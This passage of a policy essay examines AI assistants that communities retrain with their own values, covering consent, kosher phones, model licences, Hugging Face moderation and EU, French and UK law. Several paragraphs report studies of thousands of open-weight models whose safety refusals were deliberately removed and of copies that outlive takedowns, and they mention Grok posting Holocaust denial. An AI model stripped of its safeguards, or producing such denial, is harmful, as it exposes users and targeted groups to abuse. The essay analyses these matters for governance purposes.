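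His reply is convincing about friendship and faith, which nobody could make easy to lose, but much less so about software. Giving up a chatbot is in itself almost no loss, because another is a few taps away. If a woman would lose a great deal by refusing the elders' assistant, somebody has probably imposed that penalty on purpose.

### Keeping both rights and membership

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects to making women choose between their rights and their culture. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, she describes a "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". When a state gives a minority control over its own affairs to put it on an equal footing with the majority, it may unintentionally expose some of the minority's members to systematic mistreatment. At worst, those members lose their rights as citizens.

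Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) proposes dividing authority within each subject, so that neither the group nor the state controls all of it. Marriage law, for instance, covers both who belongs to a community and who gets the house after a divorce. A religious court could decide the first question and a state court the second. If the religious court gave a woman no remedy on its part, she could take that part to the state without leaving her faith. Shachar expects leaders to reform their rules rather than lose authority. The proposal is weak where women don't know they can go to the state or don't dare to.

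The same division suits an assistant. The elders' model could answer questions about fasting and prayer, and pass questions about employment law or medicine to a source the elders don't control. A woman who distrusted its advice about work could use another model for that and still ask the elders' model about scripture.

### Children

Children can't consent to an assistant as adults can, and they can't leave the community. The best-known American case on how far parents may shape a child's options is the Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept children of 14 and 15 at home after the eighth grade because they believed high school would draw them away from their religion. The Court sided with the fathers. It reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little for children who were learning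 to farm and keep house, and it considered the state's worry about children who might later leave the community speculative.

Justice Byron White agreed with the result but took that worry more seriously. He noted that many Amish children left as adults and had to make their way like everyone else (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). He would have viewed the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

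Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own wishes. He wanted the lower courts to hear the other two, since their future was at stake and one of them might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut. Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record showed that the children disagreed with their parents, though nobody had asked two of them.

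Parents who give a child the elders' assistant can appeal to the same right to pass on a religion. *Yoder* supports them less when the assistant replaces ordinary lessons, because the Amish children in that case had already had eight years of ordinary schooling. The parents cannot say that the child agreed, whether or not the assistant replaces lessons.

### Kosher phones

Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews in Israel have used "kosher" phones for almost two decades. The phones have filtered internet access or none, and many models can't send texts. Ynet's *'Kosher phone' blocks crisis hotlines* reports that the Communications Ministry approved the service in 2007, at the request of the Haredi public and phone companies, and regarded using it as the consumer's choice. A rabbinical committee decides which numbers the phones can't call.

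Somfalvi and Lukash reported in *'Kosher' phones blocking sex abuse helplines* that the committee ordered operators to block hotlines for victims of sexual abuse as well as sex lines, and that some users took legal action. Ynet noted that separate hotlines for religious women and men stayed open. The Jerusalem Post reported that LGBTQ organisations also petitioned against blocks on their helplines.

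JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a 2022 opinion piece from an Israeli policy institute, says that families without a kosher phone can't get their children into Haredi schools and find it harder to arrange marriages. Schools and matchmakers can tell who has one because kosher numbers have recognisable prefixes. According to the article, 84% of Haredi adults have kosher phones. The article is a polemic against the committee, but opponents of the system in parliament raised the same worry about social pressure.

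In 2022 the communications minister tried to let people keep their numbers when they switched from a kosher phone to an ordinary one, which would have made the prefixes useless as a sign of obedience. The High Court suspended the change, and in July 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law requiring anyone who gives up a kosher phone to give up the number too, The Jerusalem Post reported. Haredi politicians defended the law by saying that many citizens wanted it.

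Knesset members also negotiated which helplines nobody may block, as recorded in *פרוטוקול מס' 572 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2025), the minutes of a January economics committee meeting. The chairman put to a vote a version covering lines that received at least 100,000 shekels a year in government support and operated six hours a day, as well as some with more support or longer hours. Yet in early 2026 Army Radio found that kosher phones still could not reach many services, including a suicide-prevention line, according to The Jerusalem Post. One phone company replied that it didn't choose the numbers, and that subscribers had signed agreements leaving the choice to the rabbinical committee.

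That is a kind of consent, but it also covers whatever the committee later decides to block. A member who accepts the elders' assistant today might likewise be accepting every future change to it.

Many users seem to refuse quietly. The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis* quotes Shlomit, a Haredi mother of eight, who accepts most rabbinical decisions but says many women keep a second phone. In August 2026 the president of the Supreme Court, Isaac Amit, said much the same, without giving a figure. Israel National News' *‘Brazen mockery’* (2026) reports that the Haredi party Shas accused him of arrogance towards people who choose to raise children in a protected environment. If the practice is common, the 84% figure reflects what people need to be seen carrying more than what they accept.

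A state can also reduce the disadvantages of membership. Arutz Sheva's *בשורה לבעלי הטלפונים הכשרים* (2026) describes a law passed in July that requires public bodies to send their digital notices to kosher phones as voice messages, so that users don't miss deadlines or lose rights. This is close to what Shachar wants, since people keep their phones and still get what the state owes them.

### Absher

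Saudi Arabia's Absher is a government app for services such as renewing passports and paying traffic fines. Human Rights Watch (2019) described how male guardians also used it to grant or refuse women permission to travel abroad and obtain passports. The law already gave them this power, but the app made it easier to use. A woman's guardian could be her father, husband, brother or son. According to the human-rights group ECDHR, he could approve one trip or all trips and see a log of past journeys, but couldn't follow her in real time. He could also choose to receive a text message about her travel (GZERO Media, 2019).

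In August 2019 the Saudi government let women over 21 travel and get passports without a male guardian's permission. The passport department said it no longer texted the head of the family when a woman travelled, according to Saudi Gazette's *When woman is traveling, no SMS to family head* (2019). Human Rights Watch warned that the new rules didn't affirm a right to travel, so a guardian might still ask a court to stop a woman from travelling. Guardianship remains in other areas, and under the 2022 Personal Status Law a male guardian still concludes a woman's marriage contract.

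Absher shows why the user's consent can be the wrong thing to ask about. The guardian was the user, so the woman couldn't opt out by deleting the app. Similarly, if the elders gave husbands an assistant that could manage their wives' appointments, every user might consent and the wives would still have no say. Absher was a state's tool, though, so it isn't evidence about what communities do with their own technology.

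### Two versions of Case A

In the first version, the elders' assistant is one of several apps on a woman's own phone. It tells her to turn down the job because her husband objects. She can close it and ask another chatbot without anyone finding out.

A real service comes fairly close to this. In September 2026 Guard Your Eyes, an organisation that helps Orthodox Jews with internet addiction, launched an AI phone line for questions about *kedusha*, or holiness, which here mostly concerns sexual modesty and safe use of devices. According to *Ask It Anything*, a sponsored article in The Yeshiva World, the line is free and anonymous, and callers can use any phone. The AI asks about their community's standards before answering from nearly 200 vetted resources. If the description is accurate, callers can ignore an answer they dislike and lose only a few minutes.

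In the second version, the congregation's school requires families to use only the approved assistant, and the elders can read the conversations. The assistant may give the same answer about the job. But now the woman has to decide whether to ask, because if she asked about divorce, or about a clinic that sees women alone, the elders would know what she was considering before she had made up her mind.

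She is still free to leave by Kukathas's standard, since nobody would bring her back, but probably not by Galston's, because she can't safely find out how else she might live. She could buy a second phone and run a small open-weight model on it offline, so public weights can help dissenters as well as elders. But she would have to do this secretly, and it takes money and skill, which Okin argues women in her position are likely to have less of.

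The consent argument seems sound for adults in the first version and close to worthless in the second. Okin could object that even in the first version, a woman's upbringing shaped what she wants. But that is true of most religious believers, and a state that overrode her choice for this reason would be treating her like a child.

Many real communities would fall somewhere between the two. A community might have no rule against other chatbots, but its matchmakers might ask which one a family uses. By Barry's standards, a family may refuse a marriage for any reason, and the state can't do much about it. The state can more easily regulate a school that turns a child away because of her mother's chatbot, especially if the state pays for the school.

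### When consent is credible

The difference between the two versions suggests four conditions. All concern how people come to use the model, so the elders could meet them without changing their doctrine.

| Condition | Who could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only adults count as consenting | The deployer, through age checks | Checking age can destroy anonymity |
| The assistant states whose values it promotes, and announces changes | Anyone who can question it | The operator can change it after the test |
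| Members can use other models without penalty | Researchers who interview members privately; school inspectors | Members may be afraid to answer |
| The assistant doesn't inform on its users | A security auditor with access to the servers and logs | The elders may refuse access |

An age check alone can't meet the first condition, because Galston also requires that adults know about other ways of life, which they learn about mostly in school.

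A woman's consent also covers only herself. *Consent, Multiculturalism, and Exit* argues that religious women's consent to modesty and segregation rules has been central to justifying such rules in Israeli society at large. Defenders of the 2024 phone law similarly used the wishes of people who wanted the arrangement to help justify a burden on those who wanted to leave it.

Testing the model would reveal little about the last two conditions, because the same file could run on a woman's own phone, where nobody else sees her questions, or on a server that copies them to the elders. The safest design keeps everything on her device, so she doesn't have to trust an auditor. In the Knesset minutes, members didn't know how officials would confirm that a hotline really operated around the clock, and settled on a yearly statement from a lawyer or accountant. If an assistant uses a server, an auditor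 could provide a similarly modest check by certifying where it stores conversations and who can open them.

Nobody can verify remotely that a family won't lose its school place for using another chatbot. Former members are best able to say whether this happens, and groups that help people leave strictly Orthodox communities, such as Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel, already know many of them. Former members' accounts would overrepresent people who were unhappy and omit anyone who wanted to leave but couldn't.

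## Licences, hosts and services as gatekeepers

The companies that help to distribute a community's model can refuse it, even if some of the community's members can't. Suppose the elders in Case A want to put their assistant on members' phones. They need a licensed base model, somewhere to store the retrained file, computers to run it on, and perhaps an app store. At each stage, a private company could turn them away without a law or a court order.

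### What the licences forbid

A licence sets out what a developer allows other people to do with its model. Some developers attach a list of forbidden uses, such as Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* or Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers the Gemma models released before April 2026. Under OpenRAIL, a family of "responsible AI" licences, a user who puts a model to a forbidden use loses the right to use it (Gorwa and Veale 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). Other developers choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that require little more than keeping the copyright notice.

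| Licence | Hatred | Discrimination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | No clause on hate speech, but a ban on "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people or groups | Banned in jobs, credit, housing and essential services | Bans intentionally misleading people, including with disinformation |
| Gemma before version 4 | Bans content that "promotes or encourages hatred" | Bans content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people" | Bans content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead" |
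| OpenRAIL (wording varies) | Some versions ban disparaging or harassing others | Some versions ban discrimination on legally protected grounds | Bans realistic fakes of people or events without disclosure |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

The forum in Case B would clearly break Google's rule on hatred. It might have a defence under Meta's rules until somebody used the model to harass people. The party in Case C breaks both companies' terms by passing its chatbot off as neutral, but neither company's list of prohibited uses mentions political campaigning, so an openly partisan chatbot would be allowed.

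The elders' position is less clear. Meta bans discrimination in providing jobs, but the assistant provides no jobs and only advises a woman to turn one down. Google's broad wording about unfair or adverse impacts could cover that advice, and Google would decide whether it does.

The restrictions are supposed to follow the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* requires anyone who shares a retrained Gemma to bind the next user to the same rules. It also covers new models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. Google can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and that person must then delete every copy.

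Many developers also train their models to refuse what the list forbids, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Further training often weakens or removes these refusals. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed them. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken them, so the elders might weaken the model's refusals about suicide or weapons without meaning to.

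### Base models without restrictions

The lists of forbidden uses matter less than they did a year ago, because the elders can now easily choose a good base model that has none. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. People had downloaded earlier Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) promises that they can now build without "navigat[ing] prescriptive terms of service". Meta did the same in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for running on one's own equipment. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, by the analyst firm Futurum, points out that the new licence omits Llama's list. DeepSeek had already released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity did not need permission to retrain it as R1 1776.

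Meta still sometimes writes its own licence terms. It released the much larger Muse Spark Open in October under a "Muse Model License", and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions limits on commercial use.

Developers who want to call a model open source have a reason to drop restrictions on its use. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the definition that most programmers accept. Under it, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or stop people from using the software in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The rule is partly practical, because programmers combine code by thousands of authors and could hardly do so if each had a separate list of approved users. Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, also gave a political reason. He wrote that an abortion clinic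 and an anti-abortion group must be equally able to use the software, and that their dispute belongs in politics, not in licences.

By this standard Llama was never open source. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, says Muse Glimmer does have "a true open source licence" (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). She adds that the model itself isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data.

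### Can a developer enforce a restriction?

American courts have enforced some conditions in free licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court let the author of free model-railway software claim copyright infringement against a company that had ignored the licence's rules on giving credit and marking changes. Those rules govern how people copy and alter the work, which copyright covers.

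A rule against hatred is harder to enforce this way. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about bots in an online game, another federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A forum model's output about a minority has no obvious connection to those rights. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since no human author chose the numbers.

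The remaining option is contract law, under which the developer would have to show that the forum had agreed to the terms and that breaking them had caused a loss a court could compensate. Gorwa and Veale note that terms bind people more reliably if people must click to accept them, and Hugging Face lets developers require this. But someone who gets a copy of the model from a friend may never be asked to accept the terms.

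No court seems to have ruled on a value-based restriction in a model licence, and there is no well-known case of a developer suing or withdrawing a licence over the values somebody trained into its model. Developers don't seem to police other restrictions closely either. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined web applications that use models without safeguards, for purposes such as erotic role-play and writing malicious code, and found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind them were running in breach of their licences.

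Vague wording is another obstacle. A software licence from 2002 requires people to use the program "for Good, not Evil". Both the elders and a feminist group that wanted to build a rival assistant would agree to that.

A licence can still influence an organisation that cares about its reputation or has something to lose in court. A religious denomination with lawyers would probably avoid a base model whose terms its assistant might break, but an anonymous forum would not have to worry much.

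### Hugging Face and GPT-4chan

Once the elders have retrained the model, they need somewhere to host it. Hugging Face, the largest host, developed its rules largely in response to GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher trained on a hateful forum. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, required only that content be lawful, not be misleading and not infringe other people's rights, and let the company remove anything that concerned it. When Kilcher uploaded the model a year later, the company had no content policy that covered it.

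Anyone could try the model through a demonstration on its page. A graduate student who tried it four times with harmless tweets reported that one reply was a single racial slur and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called Kilcher's experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate", but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the demonstration and the one-click deployment. This kind of gating makes a model harder to reach without removing it. Staff later blocked access completely, but people had already downloaded copies.

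Gating made some sense, because it would have kept the model available to researchers. One user objected to the block because "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree that models are harder to moderate than posts, because one file can serve both research and harassment. But Hugging Face began to gate the model only after anyone could have downloaded it. Gating works much better if a host requires it before the first download.

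Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022 that had rules for comments and discussions, but for models it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company rewrote the policy, applying one list of restrictions to everything and telling users that staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people used it. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as the company's core value and says the company steps into disputes "only when necessary".

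The current version of Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It restricts, among other things, content "promoting discrimination or hate speech" and content that involves "harassment, bullying, or demeaning behavior", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face can disable a model or suspend an account. The owner can then complain to the company or go to a certified body that settles disputes out of court.

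These rules clearly cover the forum's model. They might also cover the elders' assistant, since a model that tells only wives to obey arguably promotes discrimination. But a moderator who reasoned that way would also have to remove models that accurately explain what many churches teach.

### Who reports the model?

Hugging Face doesn't check in advance whether uploads lack safeguards, and acts only when users report a model, according to Lin and colleagues. Hugging Face's help page *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository, the folder that holds a model and its documentation, opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent. Researchers lose nothing by objecting publicly to the forum's model, but a woman who objects to her own congregation's assistant would have to post where the elders can read it, although she could use a false name.

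User reports also miss many violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the company's policy. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also mentions reports of harmful uploads. If models with explicit file names stay up, one that the elders call "Family Guidance Assistant" is unlikely to attract attention.

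The best-documented case of a host enforcing a licence against political content is not reassuring. In August 2023 Hugging Face disabled a model that apparently let users generate audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political and religious activities. Hugging Face blacked out part of the complaint before publishing it, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's developers, a government or somebody else. A similar model named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him, disappeared without any published removal request.

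GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing software, seems to have handled a similar case differently. In 2021, a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitate Xi's voice because they broke Chinese law. Many were still accessible from Europe in 2023.

A licence clause against political and religious activities would exclude the elders' assistant and the party's chatbot as well as the satire. Hugging Face promises to enforce whatever licence a developer chooses, so many people outside the company write its rules. Its staff had to decide what counted as political under a ban the company had not written.

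### Companies that run models

The elders could ask members to download the file, but most people would prefer an ordinary chat window. So the elders would probably rent computing power from a cloud company or pay a model-serving company to run the model for them.

These companies have more control than a licensor, because the model runs on their machines and they can switch it off. For example, anyone can download Gemma 4's weights without accepting a list of forbidden uses. But when a hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked on Google's forum about using the same model through Google's own service (*GEMMA API. Important question*), the reply was that the company's general rules for AI services still applied. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that facilitates violent extremism, among other things. 9to5Google reports that the policy also prohibits hateful and misleading activities,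 and that Google may make exceptions for education, art or a substantial public benefit.

Such rules reduce users' privacy. To find out whether a customer's chatbot demeans people, the cloud company that runs it has to look at what the chatbot writes, and so at what users ask it. A woman who wanted to hide her questions from the elders might not want the cloud company reading them either.

The elders also have plenty of companies to choose from. Meta names seven that offer Muse Spark Open as a service and four sites where people can download it. It also says the model, though very large, runs on two desktop computers. A forum whose members can afford the hardware doesn't need a company to run the model for them, and a smaller model runs on a much cheaper machine.

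### App stores, payment firms and Gab

Apple's App Store rules ban discriminatory or mean-spirited content about religion, race, sex and similar characteristics, and Google's ban apps that promote hatred. Reviewers can try a chatbot before they approve it, but they see only a few of the answers it might give. If a store rejects the elders' assistant, members can still use it as a website or, on most Android phones, install the app from outside the store.

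Gab, the social network behind the chatbot Arya, has experienced most of these kinds of exclusion. Apple refused its app, and Google removed the app from its store in August 2017 for hate speech. In October 2018 a man who had posted on Gab murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Within days PayPal and Stripe stopped handling Gab's payments, its hosting company dropped it, and GoDaddy, which managed its web address, told it to move the address to another registrar. Gab was offline for about a week, until the registrar Epik agreed to take the address.

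In 2019 Gab rebuilt its network on Mastodon, free software for running social networks. Mastodon's developers publicly opposed Gab but could not forbid it to use their code, because they had released it under an open-source licence. The change also let people reach Gab through other developers' Mastodon apps, until several of those developers blocked it.

The exclusions cost Gab money and time, but it survived them and built Arya, which both major app stores later accepted.

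Payment firms can put more pressure on a business than critics can. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But Civitai announced the ban in advance, and its users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Payment firms have no such power over the forum in Case B, which gives its model away.

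### How long copies last

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safety limits. Of these, 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers, and 3,471 held the altered originals. There were on average 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies.

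10a Labs concludes that taking down an original model does little, because other people have usually copied it to other accounts and sites. Its main example is an account that had published 936 compressed copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face. The company says copies of these models persist elsewhere but does not say how many. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account.

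Lin and colleagues likewise found that 33% of the 11,598 models they identified as uncensored had spread to five other platforms. Removal can also fail on a single site. GitHub took down DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, in 2019, but still hosted several imitations in 2023.

The figures are approximate. 10a Labs found the repositories mostly through keywords and had another AI model sort them, without human checks. Lin and colleagues included some base models that never had safeguards, one of which had more than 19 million downloads. Neither study counted models that someone had given an ideology. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it a particular doctrine, and people may want such a model for reasons that wouldn't lead them to copy the elders' assistant.

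Copying depends on demand. Some of the accounts that make compressed copies do so on request, and three of them produced 52% of the total. Nobody is likely to request a model that a congregation of 300 people trained on its own sermons. If Hugging Face removed it, strangers might never find it again, although the elders would still have their file. GPT-4chan was notorious, and people posted copies almost at once. Removal therefore seems to work best on obscure models, which worry outsiders least. Publicity about a removal may also create demand.

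A host could affect many more models by acting against the few accounts that do most of the copying than by removing originals one by one. But some of these accounts also convert ordinary models. Uncensored models make up only 6% of what one of the three largest accounts produces, so closing that account would mostly remove files that nobody had complained about.

### Should companies judge values?

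Critics object that these companies are unelected and should not decide which values a community may express. Some executives share the worry. In 2017 Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, stopped protecting a neo-Nazi website from attacks. He then told staff that he had done so because he woke up in a bad mood, and that nobody should have that power.

Companies can also pass on the wishes of governments. The Chinese company Baichuan published one model's licence only in Chinese, and the licence requires users to obey Chinese law. A Tibetan community that retrained the model to speak about the community's history might break the licence. Companies also have their own interests. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated flaws in a Microsoft email program, although security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available. In 2024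 Meta gave the American military permission to use Llama, although its policy banned military uses.

The companies can reply that they are also free to refuse, as Kukathas's theory and the reasoning in *Moody* both suggest. Leaving a model online is also a decision, and Hugging Face has no more democratic mandate for that than for taking one down.

This reply is convincing as long as the elders can go elsewhere. They can choose among several hosts and many companies that serve models, or they can use a private website. The reply is much weaker for payments, because a few card networks handle most of them and an organisation they all reject has few other ways to collect money online. Payment firms should probably refuse only what is illegal, while a host can reasonably set stricter rules.

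A company can also judge some things better than others. Hugging Face can check whether a party's chatbot carries the party's name, and whether a model describes a minority as stupid by nature. To remove the elders' assistant, it would have to decide which religious teachings about marriage are acceptable, which it has no special competence to do. Hugging Face would not be endorsing the assistant by leaving it online, and other companies could still decline to run it.

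Fair procedures would answer part of the objection. A host could publish its reasons, say who complained and let the owner appeal. GitHub has shown that this is possible. In 2020 it removed a program for downloading videos when the American recording industry complained, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a million-dollar fund to help other developers contest such complaints. A small religious community can't count on an outcry, so it needs a formal appeal more than the developers of a popular program do.

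The elders, the forum and the party would meet the same companies on the way to a user's phone.

| Gate | Who decides | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer of the base model | Organisations that fear a lawsuit or bad publicity | Anyone who ignores the terms or starts from a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT |
| Host | Staff at Hugging Face or a rival, usually after a report | Easy discovery and new downloads from that site | Use of existing copies, or sharing through other sites |
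| Cloud or model-serving company | The company, under its own terms | A chatbot that runs on its machines | A model on the group's own computers or a member's phone |
| App store | Reviewers at Apple and Google | An app in the store | A website, or an Android app from another source |
| Payment firm | Processors and card networks | Subscriptions and card donations | Models that people give away |

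## What the law can require

A host can remove the forum's model only from its own site, but a government can fine people, imprison them or order every company in the country to act. It can use those powers on anyone who trains a model, publishes or hosts its file, runs it as a service or uses its answers. Very few laws prohibit training or publishing a model because of its values. Most of the relevant rules apply later, when an answer reaches the public or affects somebody's job, loan or home.

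### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) distinguishes general-purpose models, such as Llama, from AI systems, the products that people build on them. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, among other duties, but a group that retrains one rarely takes on those duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under guidelines from 2025, the group takes them on only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If nobody knows that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses a "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

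Community models fall far below this. Suppose the elders in Case A retrain a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 sermons of 3,000 words each. That is about 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, or 60 million if the training goes through the sermons three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × 8 billion × 60 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

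The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 10,000 times as much. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even a group that crossed it would have duties only for its own changes.

The Act also has exemptions that help communities. Its current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. The forum in Case B could therefore release its model as a ready-made chatbot with almost no duties under the Act.

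Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the Act in July, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026 and bring the total to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. None of the ten bans concerns a model's opinions.

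One ban that could still apply to a community model is on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It covers those that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. If the elders trained an assistant to deny that a clinic exists, and a woman went untreated as a result, the ban might apply. It would not apply to an assistant that openly told her to ask her husband first, because she would understand the instruction.

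The Act is stricter about the party chatbot in Case C. It classes AI intended to influence votes as high-risk, along with AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Anyone who provides such a system will have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but the party will not have to make its chatbot neutral. The July amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

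The Act's transparency rules require a chatbot's maker to let people know they are talking to a machine, but not to disclose whose values it promotes. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires a label naming the sponsor. It probably covers a political party's chatbot, although lawmakers mainly had advertisements in mind.

### Chatbots and the Digital Services Act

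The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or find other people's content, such as hosts, social networks and search engines. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content mostly to national law. As a host, Hugging Face has to let people report illegal files, and it can become liable if it learns that a file is illegal and does nothing.

Chatbots fit this scheme awkwardly, because they write their own answers. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by researchers at the think tank The Future Society, argued that ChatGPT was a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that composes answers from the web is a search engine even if it doesn't return a list of links. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first time it had put a chatbot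 in the DSA's strictest category, which is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, fundamental rights and public security, and to give approved researchers access to data. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's designation under the Act is based on its 159.1 million search users. It is unclear whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess those too.

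No community model comes near 45 million users. If the elders' assistant answers only from its own weights, it is probably neither a search engine nor a platform, so it probably falls outside the DSA entirely. But if the forum's members post their model's output on Reddit, which the Commission has put in the strict category for services of that size, Reddit must treat those posts like any others.

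### Incitement and Holocaust denial

German law makes it a crime to incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or to attack people's dignity by maliciously insulting them as members of a group, in a way likely to disturb the public peace. In 2020 a court in Cologne held that the offence also protects women, in the case of a man whose website described them as second-class human beings. Advising wives to obey their husbands is much milder than that. French law also punishes incitement to hatred, including on grounds of sex. Denying the Holocaust in public can be a crime in Germany, and Holocaust denial has been a crime in France since 1990.

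When a chatbot wrote the words, it is hard to decide who committed the crime. A person who knowingly posts the output is easy to prosecute. An operator is harder to prosecute, because these offences generally require intent and the operator may not have wanted or foreseen the answer. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights could count as distributing illegal content, since the file contains no readable statements and the model produces them only when prompted.

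France is testing part of this in a case involving xAI's chatbot Grok. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on X, Musk's social network, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still online two days later, after a million views. Paris prosecutors added the post to an investigation of X opened in January 2025 after a complaint about biased algorithms. They later added sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. X denied the original allegations and called the investigation politically motivated, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

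Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation makes someone an official suspect but is not a conviction. Newsday reported that the suspected offences include complicity in denying crimes against humanity through Grok. At the end of August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

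To charge complicity, the prosecutors would not have to argue that Grok itself committed a crime, but they would have to connect the post to something that people at the companies did or knowingly allowed. That would be easier to show against the forum in Case B, whose members chose hateful posts as training data, than against a company whose chatbot produced a denial that nobody had asked for.

### The gap in British law

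The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) requires online services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The elders' assistant meets all three conditions. When Gab's chatbot Arya replies to posts on X, the Act covers those replies as content on a social network, but it may not cover a private conversation with Arya.

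In April 2026 Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad. They may do so only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, had objected that the power was very broad but not "matched by substance" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She and others wanted new criminal offences for chatbots. MPs rejected a proposal to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026).

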